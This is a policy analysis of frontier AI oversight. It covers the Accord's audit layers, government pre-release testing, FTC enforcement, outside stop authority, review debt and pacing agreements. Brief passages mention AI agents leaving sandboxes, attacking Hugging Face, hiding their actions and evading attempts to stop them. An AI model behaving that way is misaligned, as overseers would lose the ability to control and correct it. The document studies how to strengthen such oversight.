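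An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The Accord does not specify whether the team can include people who built the controls, whether it can delay a release, or whom it reports to. Crowell & Moring points out that many developers already have internal safety teams, so some signatories may need to change very little.

For the third layer, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord does not specify auditor qualifications, standards of independence or testing methods, or require the results to be reported or published. The government does not choose or approve the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped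 design the controls, or leave the largest risks out of the scope. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord's text does omit them.

The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company designs a monitor to review one in every hundred actions by its agents, an auditor could confirm that it does so without considering whether the other 99 matter.

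Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find. This could matter a good deal, because bad news bypasses the executives who want to release the model. But the Accord does not specify how the committee should operate or what it must do about a serious finding. The directors could read that a safeguard had failed, accept management's plan to repair it later, and allow the release.

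The main difference between the Accord and pure self-governance is that an auditor also sees the evidence. The company still judges whether the evidence is good enough and decides whether to stop. It presumably pays the auditor too, since the Accord provides no other source of money. Any signatory can leave, though doing so would damage its reputation.

### The milestones of 3 December

The Accord had no deadlines until December. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, has since taken up the work of implementing the Accord. The force, whose leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. When it started work, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence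 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December, members of the force met representatives of the signatories and set dates. The White House's wording, as CNA reports it, is firmer for some steps than for others.

| Date | Step | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
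| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | The companies "will aim to" |

The first three steps are firm promises, although they are not legally binding. The board meeting is only an aim, so a company that misses the date does not break a promise.

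The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will check. The auditors could help expose weak standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is poorly placed to judge it. By the end of December, a company only has to announce a process for implementing controls, which it could do before any of the controls work. None of the four steps requires an auditor to finish or publish an assessment.

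The dates still make the Accord easier to test. By February, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met. If Anthropic and OpenAI have auditors, that will be weak evidence that the Accord changed anything, because both had promised, 17 days before signing it, to admit outside evaluators. Signatories that had made no such promise will be a better test.

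### Government testing before release

The US government also tests models under separate voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, the central role in a new scheme.

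The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Developers can request this decision while the model is still in development.

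The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

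The order gives the government no power to block a release after a bad test result. Testers can share their assessment with the developer and try to persuade it to wait, add safeguards or limit early access. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as did the May draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had earlier, however, compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines.

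The government has other powers, however. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release in July.

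*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The center is a critic of the administration, and its claim that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is an inference. But OpenAI's own announcement shows that a government request changed the terms of a major release.

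Export controls give the testing scheme more force than the Accord has, but make it less predictable. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it. A developer therefore can't show that it met the standard, and the public can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

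The scheme is also narrow. The NSA's test covers cyber capabilities. The 30-day window comes just before a model leaves the company, which is too late to prevent incidents during internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### The record of earlier promises

The Biden administration obtained a first round of voluntary safety commitments in July and September 2023. Fifteen companies made them, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments included testing systems before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights.

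Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

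A company that scored zero on this rubric may still have had good security for its weights without disclosing it, and some secrecy about defences is reasonable. But a promise that outsiders cannot check puts little pressure on the company that made it. The Accord has the same weakness, because it does not require companies to publish their audits.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. A dozen companies now have frameworks, so the promise to publish seems to have had some effect, although Anthropic and a few others had written theirs before Seoul.

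The promise to hold back models has proved less durable than the promise to publish documents, since it is much harder for a company to give up a model while its rivals carry on. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, no government or other signatory had any way under the Seoul commitments to stop it.

Companies also have a mixed record on promises to allow government testing. In 2023, leading developers pledged to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had allowed access before release, according to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said at the time that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

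OpenAI and Anthropic signed a similar agreement with the US institute in August 2024. The full text was not public, and the announcement specified no consequences for a company that disregarded a bad result. Haven called accountability the "missing link". Two years later, the text of the June order also lacked an accountability mechanism, and the administration used export controls instead.

### Whether a broken promise counts as deception

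Consumer protection law can give a voluntary promise some legal force. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that break their own published privacy policies. The FTC also brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States.

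Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC would have to show that the company said or omitted something in a way likely to mislead, that consumers who interpreted the claim reasonably would have been misled, and that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

Much of the Accord is too vague for such a case. A company accused of lacking "robust" controls could say that they were robust by its own standards, and there is no agreed definition to judge them against. The December milestones are easier to enforce. If a company announced in January that an independent auditor was monitoring its models but had not hired one, the FTC could cite a plainly false statement. The FTC could also demand internal documents, which journalists and rivals cannot do.

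Materiality would be harder to prove. The FTC would have to argue that customers chose a model partly because of the company's safety claims. This seems plausible for a hospital or bank that gives AI agents access to its systems, but less so for someone planning a holiday with a chatbot. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had repeated its safety promise in its sales material than if it had only signed it at the White House.

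The usual remedy is an order that forbids further misrepresentation, often for 20 years, and may require regular outside assessments. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, made it harder to recover money for consumers. The large penalties come when a company violates an order. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises without a fine, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement.

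Enforcement of deception law is slow compared with AI development. The law also targets false statements, so a company could avoid liability by openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it. Anthropic announced its new policy in February rather than pretending to follow the old one, and deception law gives companies a reason to do the same. It may also encourage them to make vaguer promises.

It is also uncertain whether the FTC would be willing to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he should know what the signatories have agreed to do. But if the FTC acted, he would be taking action against companies whose cooperation the force needs. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

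### First step or substitute for law

Supporters of the Accord can point to its statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. According to National Law Review, the Accord is more important as a model for regulation than as regulation. Congress could require the same four layers and let a regulator set minimum standards for auditors. Such a law might stay useful longer than one that prescribed technical safeguards, because companies could change their methods as models changed.

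An accord also lets companies and auditors practise before mistakes carry legal consequences. If the first audits show that nobody can reliably test a certain control, legislators can avoid requiring such a test. Promises can lead to rules quickly, as when Biden built his executive order of October 2023 on commitments made that year. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, undoing that step towards binding rules.

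Critics fear that the Accord will take the place of a law. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. An accord can weaken the case for all three, because politicians can say they have acted and companies can argue that legislators should wait for the results. If the results stay private, legislators have no obvious point at which to stop waiting.

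So far there is little sign that the Accord has stopped legislators. Crowell & Moring report that California enacted a process for validating AI auditors in October, after the signing, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called for federal legislation two months later. The risk that the Accord will displace legislation is greater in Washington, where the president opposes a law and can offer the Accord as an alternative.

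## Giving an outsider the authority to stop

An outside body can have up to four powers over a frontier developer. It can see the company's models and records, publish what it finds, delay an action for a fixed time, or stop the action altogether. The company can proceed once a delay expires, but a stop lasts until someone with authority lifts it. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can see models and records and, within limits, publish their findings. A critical report may embarrass a company into waiting, but the company still decides whether to proceed.

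Few rules provide for the power to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could run again.

Export controls in effect stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, although no law had been written for that purpose. The controls came three days after Fable 5's public release and covered only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities,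 and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process "grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the method.

The two sides were arguing about what evidence justifies a stop, what it should cover and what should end it. A contract could settle all three in advance.

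### What a contract would have to settle

A company can agree to let an outsider stop some of its actions before any law requires it, in the same contract that gives evaluators access. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing a short list of actions that a supervisor could halt: starting a training run above a stated amount of computation, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). The person holding this authority would not report to the chief executive. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no frontier developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

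Suppose a supervisor discovers that agents in a test have reached an outside server. Leaving the sandbox is on the list of grounds for a stop, so the supervisor can halt the test. Under the contract, one unexplained connection might be enough to justify a 72-hour emergency stop. A longer stop would require a written finding that the agents could do it again, and only an independent body could extend the stop. The company could appeal, and a panel would have to answer within five days. These periods are invented, since Rosenbacke and colleagues leave such details open.

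The contract also has to specify who, if anyone, can override the supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and publishing every override, with the name and reasons of the person who made it. That helps, but if the chief executive can override any order, an order to stop is in effect only advice, though ignoring it would be embarrassing. A stronger contract would give that power to the appeal panel instead.

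*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends taking a serious concern to a government body if the company's board does not resolve it. The agreement would specify the body, the conditions for approaching it and how to share sensitive evidence.

An order to stop also has to work technically. Perez warns that halting an AI agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, and that a capable system may evade the attempt. For the same study, two language models coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez retained. Where a stop had been possible, the technical means were mostly missing in incidents involving agents, while someone with the authority to stop was mostly missing in cases of informational and economic harm. The contract should therefore list every place where the agents could run, including rented cloud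 servers, and require the company to practise shutting them down.

Enforcing the contract in court would be difficult. The usual remedy for breach is money to cover the other party's loss, and an evaluator loses almost nothing when a company trains a model too early. The parties could agree on a large sum in advance, but US courts may refuse to enforce it if it works as a penalty. A judge could order the company to halt, but the order might not come before the model is released.

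Building the supervisor's consent into the process would be more practical. A cloud provider could agree not to start a listed training run until both the company and the supervisor had approved it. The company would then need the provider's help to break its promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to do business only with supervised developers.

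### The proposal for publication, contract and law

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the contract as the second step in a three-step plan. The first is publication, which a company can start alone, and the third is law, which would bind companies that refuse to sign a contract. For now, they ask only for publication. A company would disclose how it makes decisions rather than what its models can do, so it would give away little to competitors.

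The plan starts with a named person for each consequential decision, including earlier choices that shape a release, such as which evaluations to run. Before anyone acts on the decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course, then add the outcome later. A public summary would name the decision-maker, but the supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential to protect junior staff.

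If something went wrong, reviewers would judge how the person made the decision rather than the outcome. Otherwise people would choose whatever was easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, because an agent can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it is no longer involved.

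The second measure is the supervisor with authority to stop, whom developers would pay through a pooled fund. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The body would have five to seven members, none from the companies it judges, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of its funding.

The plan is unclear about what this body would do. Under the proposed terms, it would read companies' answers about who holds control and would not inspect models. Yet it would also decide whether to extend an emergency stop and define what counts as a completed safety review. Both tasks require technical judgement, so the body would need its own experts or have to rely on the supervisor it is meant to check.

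The third measure is to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

Nobody has tried this combination of measures on a frontier developer. The paper collects 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to automatic halts in stock trading, but presents them as illustrations rather than evidence that the plan would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends, which is a reason to want an independent trial, especially of the decision records. They received no funding for the paper and used language models to help draft it.

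### Review debt

Suppose a company builds a new generation of models every four months, and its one independent team needs six months for each review. The team starts on the first generation when training begins and then reviews the others in order.

| Generation | Ready for release | Review finished | Review finishes late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| 2 | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
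| 3 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| 4 | Month 16 | Month 24 | 8 months |

After a year, the company has built three generations and the team has reviewed two. After two years, the company has built six and the team has reviewed four. Generation *n* is ready at month 4*n* and its review ends at month 6*n*, which is 2*n* months later. Although the team works at the same speed throughout, the company learns less from each successive review about the models it is using by then.

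A second team would stop the delay from growing. Each review could start when training began and would finish two months after the model was ready, when the company would be halfway through building the next generation. To remove the remaining delay, the company would have to speed up the reviews or wait.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call the underlying problem review debt. A company builds it up by training or deploying a new generation of models before anyone has adequately assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new capabilities of the last one. The number of unreviewed models is only a rough measure of this debt, because one model that has learned to hide its actions may matter more than several with minor faults. A team could also skip an old model to review the newest. That might be sensible, but the old model could still be running somewhere.

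Spending four months each on building and checking would not prove the models were safe. A review can finish on time and still use the wrong tests, while a shorter one may find the important problem. The company could also start timing the building late or narrow the definition of a complete review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to time both stages and the independent body to define a complete review.

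Under the proposal, the two times are a warning sign, but the decision to pause would depend on a separate rule, published in advance, about what the company must finish before its next major step. For example, the company might have to explain every incident in which an agent left its sandbox before starting another large training run. The company could publish such a rule on its own, but a contract would let the supervisor enforce it.

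### Escalation before a stop

A supervisor whose only power was to halt a training run would probably use it too rarely, because most problems would not justify the cost. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argue for combining persuasion with sanctions. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls their model arguably the most influential account of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

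In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1989), Braithwaite set out the idea as an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. Most cases end near the bottom of the pyramid because the company knows the regulator can go further. The regulator also becomes lenient again once the company cooperates, which gives the company a reason to reform.

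Braithwaite argues that companies act from mixed motives. Companies that care mainly about profit will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion, but a regulator that punishes every mistake loses the goodwill of companies that want to comply and spends its time in court instead of inspecting. Persuasion matters most where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in frontier AI.

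The penalties in the middle of the pyramid make the threat at the top believable. Braithwaite gives the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air. The station knows that the regulator can use such a drastic penalty only in extraordinary cases. An AI supervisor would therefore need smaller powers too, such as limiting how many agents run at once, cutting off a test's internet access or holding a release for two weeks.

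The evidence for the theory is weaker than its influence suggests. Braithwaite and colleagues studied 96 Australian agencies and identified a group that almost never used its enormous powers, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite called his proposals tentative. A page on his website, *Responsive regulation*, lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, but he invented the approach and selected the studies himself.

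### FINMA and Credit Suisse

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, spent years escalating its demands on Credit Suisse, one of the country's two large global banks. Clients still lost confidence in the bank, and its rival UBS took it over in an emergency deal in March 2023.

In its account of the crisis, FINMA (2023) counts 43 preliminary investigations of the bank since 2012, nine reprimands and 11 completed enforcement proceedings. From 2018 to 2022, its staff carried out 108 on-site reviews and found 382 points requiring action, 113 of which they rated as high or critical risks. FINMA also restricted some of the bank's activities and raised its capital requirements. It concludes that it "exhausted its options and legal powers".

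Switzerland's Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) disagreed. It found the supervision intensive but not effective enough, and regretted that FINMA had not withdrawn its recognition of the bank's guarantee of proper business conduct. Swiss law makes this guarantee a condition of running a bank, so withdrawing recognition would have been much more serious than another reprimand. In the summary of its full report, the committee adds that FINMA had to repeat some demands for years but rarely turned them into formal orders.

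FINMA had also weakened one of its own triggers. In 2017 it granted the bank's parent company a "regulatory filter", which cancelled out the effect of a coming change in accounting rules on its reported capital. FINMA expected the filter to be worth about 8 billion francs, but it was worth 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it in 2019. Without it, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. Because the filter made the bank appear to have enough capital, FINMA did not have to order it to raise more. An AI supervisor could make the same mistake by exempting a type of training run from a threshold, since those runs would then never count as crossing it.

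FINMA (2024) blames gaps in its powers, saying it lacked tools that regulators elsewhere have, including fines, earlier intervention and a regime for holding individual managers responsible. This fits Braithwaite's argument for intermediate sanctions, but it does not explain why FINMA made so little use of the formal orders it could already issue. Stronger action might not have saved the bank. The committee blamed years of mismanagement by the bank's leaders and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis.

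A contract for AI could make this kind of drift harder. If a company missed a deadline, the supervisor would have to move to the next step or record why it hadn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want someone to review a supervisor's decisions not to act.

Switzerland now plans to add the missing steps. Mondaq's *Federal Council Launches Consultation On Amendments To Banking Act And Liquidity Ordinance* (2026) describes a proposal that would let FINMA intervene before a bank breaks the law or risks insolvency, and fine it up to 10% of its average annual operating income. According to Bluewin's *Federal Council Wants to Tighten the Reins on Bank Executives*, the changes could take effect in early 2029 at the earliest, almost six years after the takeover.

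### Withdrawal, mistaken stops and oversight of the supervisor

Unlike a bank, which cannot cancel its supervision, an AI company supervised under a contract can leave it. The company has most reason to leave when the supervisor is about to halt a project that represents years of work. It could also avoid the contract by restructuring or by moving the project to a country the contract does not cover. A notice period during which existing stops remain in force would help, as would an independent duty for the cloud provider to honour those stops.

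Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract can bind only companies that choose to sign it, and that lasting oversight requires licensing and sanctions set in law. They would also delay the binding stops until enough developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind the rest. A contract would still bind a company more firmly than its own safety framework does.

Outsiders will also stop some safe work. Perez uses the emergency button on an escalator to illustrate the risks of failing to stop and of stopping needlessly. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a trapped man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. But pressing it when nothing is wrong can also injure people. A low threshold for stopping AI work will disrupt harmless projects, while a high one will let dangerous ones continue.

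The right threshold for a stop depends on the cost of stopping unnecessarily and the cost of failing to stop. If a two-week hold costs a company $20 million and the harm at stake would cost $2 billion, the hold is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that harm. A six-month stop would need much stronger evidence. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely for a new model, but the calculation supports making short stops easy to impose and hard to extend. The contract should also protect a supervisor who acts in good faith from being sued for the cost of a mistaken stop. Otherwise, a small nonprofit that could not pay for one delayed training run would hesitate to order a stop.

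Someone also has to watch the supervisor, who may become too close to the company or too afraid of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the company. They admit that every overseer needs another and that no arrangement ends the chain. Ayres and Braithwaite argue for giving public interest groups more power in regulation, which could bring in people who depend on neither side. An AI contract might give such a group the right to read the supervisor's reasons for not acting.

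The officials who oversee a supervisor can also weaken it. The Swiss committee found that FINMA had faced growing political pressure in the years before the crisis, and that relations between its chair and the finance minister had deteriorated. The chair resigned at the end of 2020, midway through his second term, and the government appointed a successor on that minister's recommendation.

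## Agreements among competitors to limit the pace of development

A contract that lets an outsider stop one developer does not slow its rivals, but several companies could accept the same limit on pace. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work and outside checks can keep up.

In autumn 2026 two developers slowed down without such an agreement. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) recounts, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run. Google did not visibly slow down to match them, and it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had probably done most of the work on those models before its rivals paused,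 so the releases don't show that it took advantage of the slowdown.

### Why one company's restraint may not slow the field

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's result first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

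Inspection and penalties can change the result. Suppose the companies agree to pace, an inspector detects cheating with probability *p*, and a company caught cheating loses *f*. Cheating on a rival that keeps its word is then worth 4 − *pf* on average, so the agreement holds if 4 − *pf* is less than 3. The inspector has to detect more than half of all cheating if the penalty is 2, but only more than a tenth if it is 10. Heavy penalties can make up for weak inspection, but only if the companies believe that someone would impose them.

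The game also changes if both companies share the danger. A company that races alone may win the market, but it would suffer too if its AI system escaped control. Suppose this lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. A company now prefers to pace if it expects its rival to pace, even without a penalty, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race, because 1 is better than 0. If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, pacing is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A should pace only if *q* is above one half. Two companies that both want to slow down could therefore still race because they don't trust each other.

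Some critics of the AI companies would set the numbers even lower. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). In the game, he would value any race below 0, so pacing would be the better choice even for a company that paces alone.

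Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he thinks good practices can spread by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates do this. This is his own account. A practice that helps with recruitment is also easier to copy than one that delays a product.

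### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment binds a company only once a stated number or set of other companies have made the same commitment. This protects the first company to sign from pacing alone, which gets it 0 in the original game. If A signs a commitment that takes effect only when B signs, A can keep racing until then and still get 1. Once B signs, both pace and get 3. Either company could still cheat afterwards, so the agreement would also need inspection and penalties.

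When more than two companies are involved, they have to decide how many must sign for an agreement to take effect. If all must sign, any one of them can block it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a June post on the independent blog Tech Trenches, raises this objection to Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because it applied only if every rival did the same.

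If an agreement takes effect once three of four developers sign it, the fourth can keep developing at full speed while the others slow down. The three might accept this if the fourth is years behind, but probably not if it leads the field. It would therefore be better for the agreement to name the companies that must sign than to require a certain number of signatures. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used a similar condition, taking effect based on the ratifying countries' share of consumption as well as their number.

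The condition also has to cover what happens if a named company leaves or cheats, because the others will want to be free to race again. A rule that releases them makes signing safer, but it lets one company end the agreement for everyone.

### The coordinated pausing proposal of 2023

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a way for competing developers to pause work together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the other developers learn of the failure. They then pause work on similar models, restrict access to any already in use and stop publishing related research. Work resumes only after an investigation, new safeguards and another set of tests, which could be harder than the first.

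Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
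| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They see voluntary pausing only as a stopgap. They doubt that companies would sign a legally binding pausing agreement, and a company that did could decide to pay the penalty and keep developing. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising, because one organisation would apply the same tests to every company and could check, at least partly, whether a company had paused. If each company used a different auditor, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

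Alaga and Schuett left the hardest details open, including how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and what makes two models similar. In 2023 they thought only one organisation, ARC Evals, could act as the mutual auditor. ARC Evals is now METR, and its role at Anthropic and OpenAI is much weaker than the one they proposed. It cannot make either company pause because of what it finds at the other.

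### The employee letter and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to pace frontier AI development. Coordinated pausing would have stopped work after a particular test result, but the debate had moved to slowing progress more generally. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* explains that the main dispute is whether to restrict the use of AI to design better AI.

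The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the same blog, Noahpinion. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but was less sure how much this would speed up capabilities or create severe risks. It favoured some preparation, partly because public anger about disruption could otherwise lead to crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Under its proposal, if pacing became necessary, the government would set thresholds at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks, then give companies that exceeded them incentives to reallocate their resources.

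In September, Amodei began to support limiting the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is his worry about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. His personal forecast was that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

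In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling capable agents. Researchers can learn much more about this from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators at every frontier company, to verify any later commitments on pace. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps could overlap, but the first is the only one Anthropic could take by itself.

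### Five principles for a federal law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, details the domestic part of the plan. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles for legislation, which would apply only to frontier companies. These companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and again before releasing it. They would also have to report serious incidents and admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models, and officials could block any training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk.

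The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Amodei uses it more broadly, for everything from AI writing code to filter data to models building one successor after another without human understanding. He calls the extreme case "full RSI" and wants to prevent it with a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, except probably for narrow safety purposes. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

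Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with them, and could block a model that crossed a threshold without meeting the standards. Unlike with the power to block unacceptable risks, the agency would not have to show that the model posed an imminent danger. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds.

He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and thinks companies that obey them should still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that the risk assessments would have much effect, because he thinks xAI or Meta could easily write a report that met the requirements but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its main safety policy.

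### Anthropic's first steps

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, and safety work is exempt. Amodei argues that even this wait prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

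Outsiders have little way to verify that Anthropic delayed a training run. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. The blog finds some support for the claim in Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently delayed training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did change its schedule in some way.

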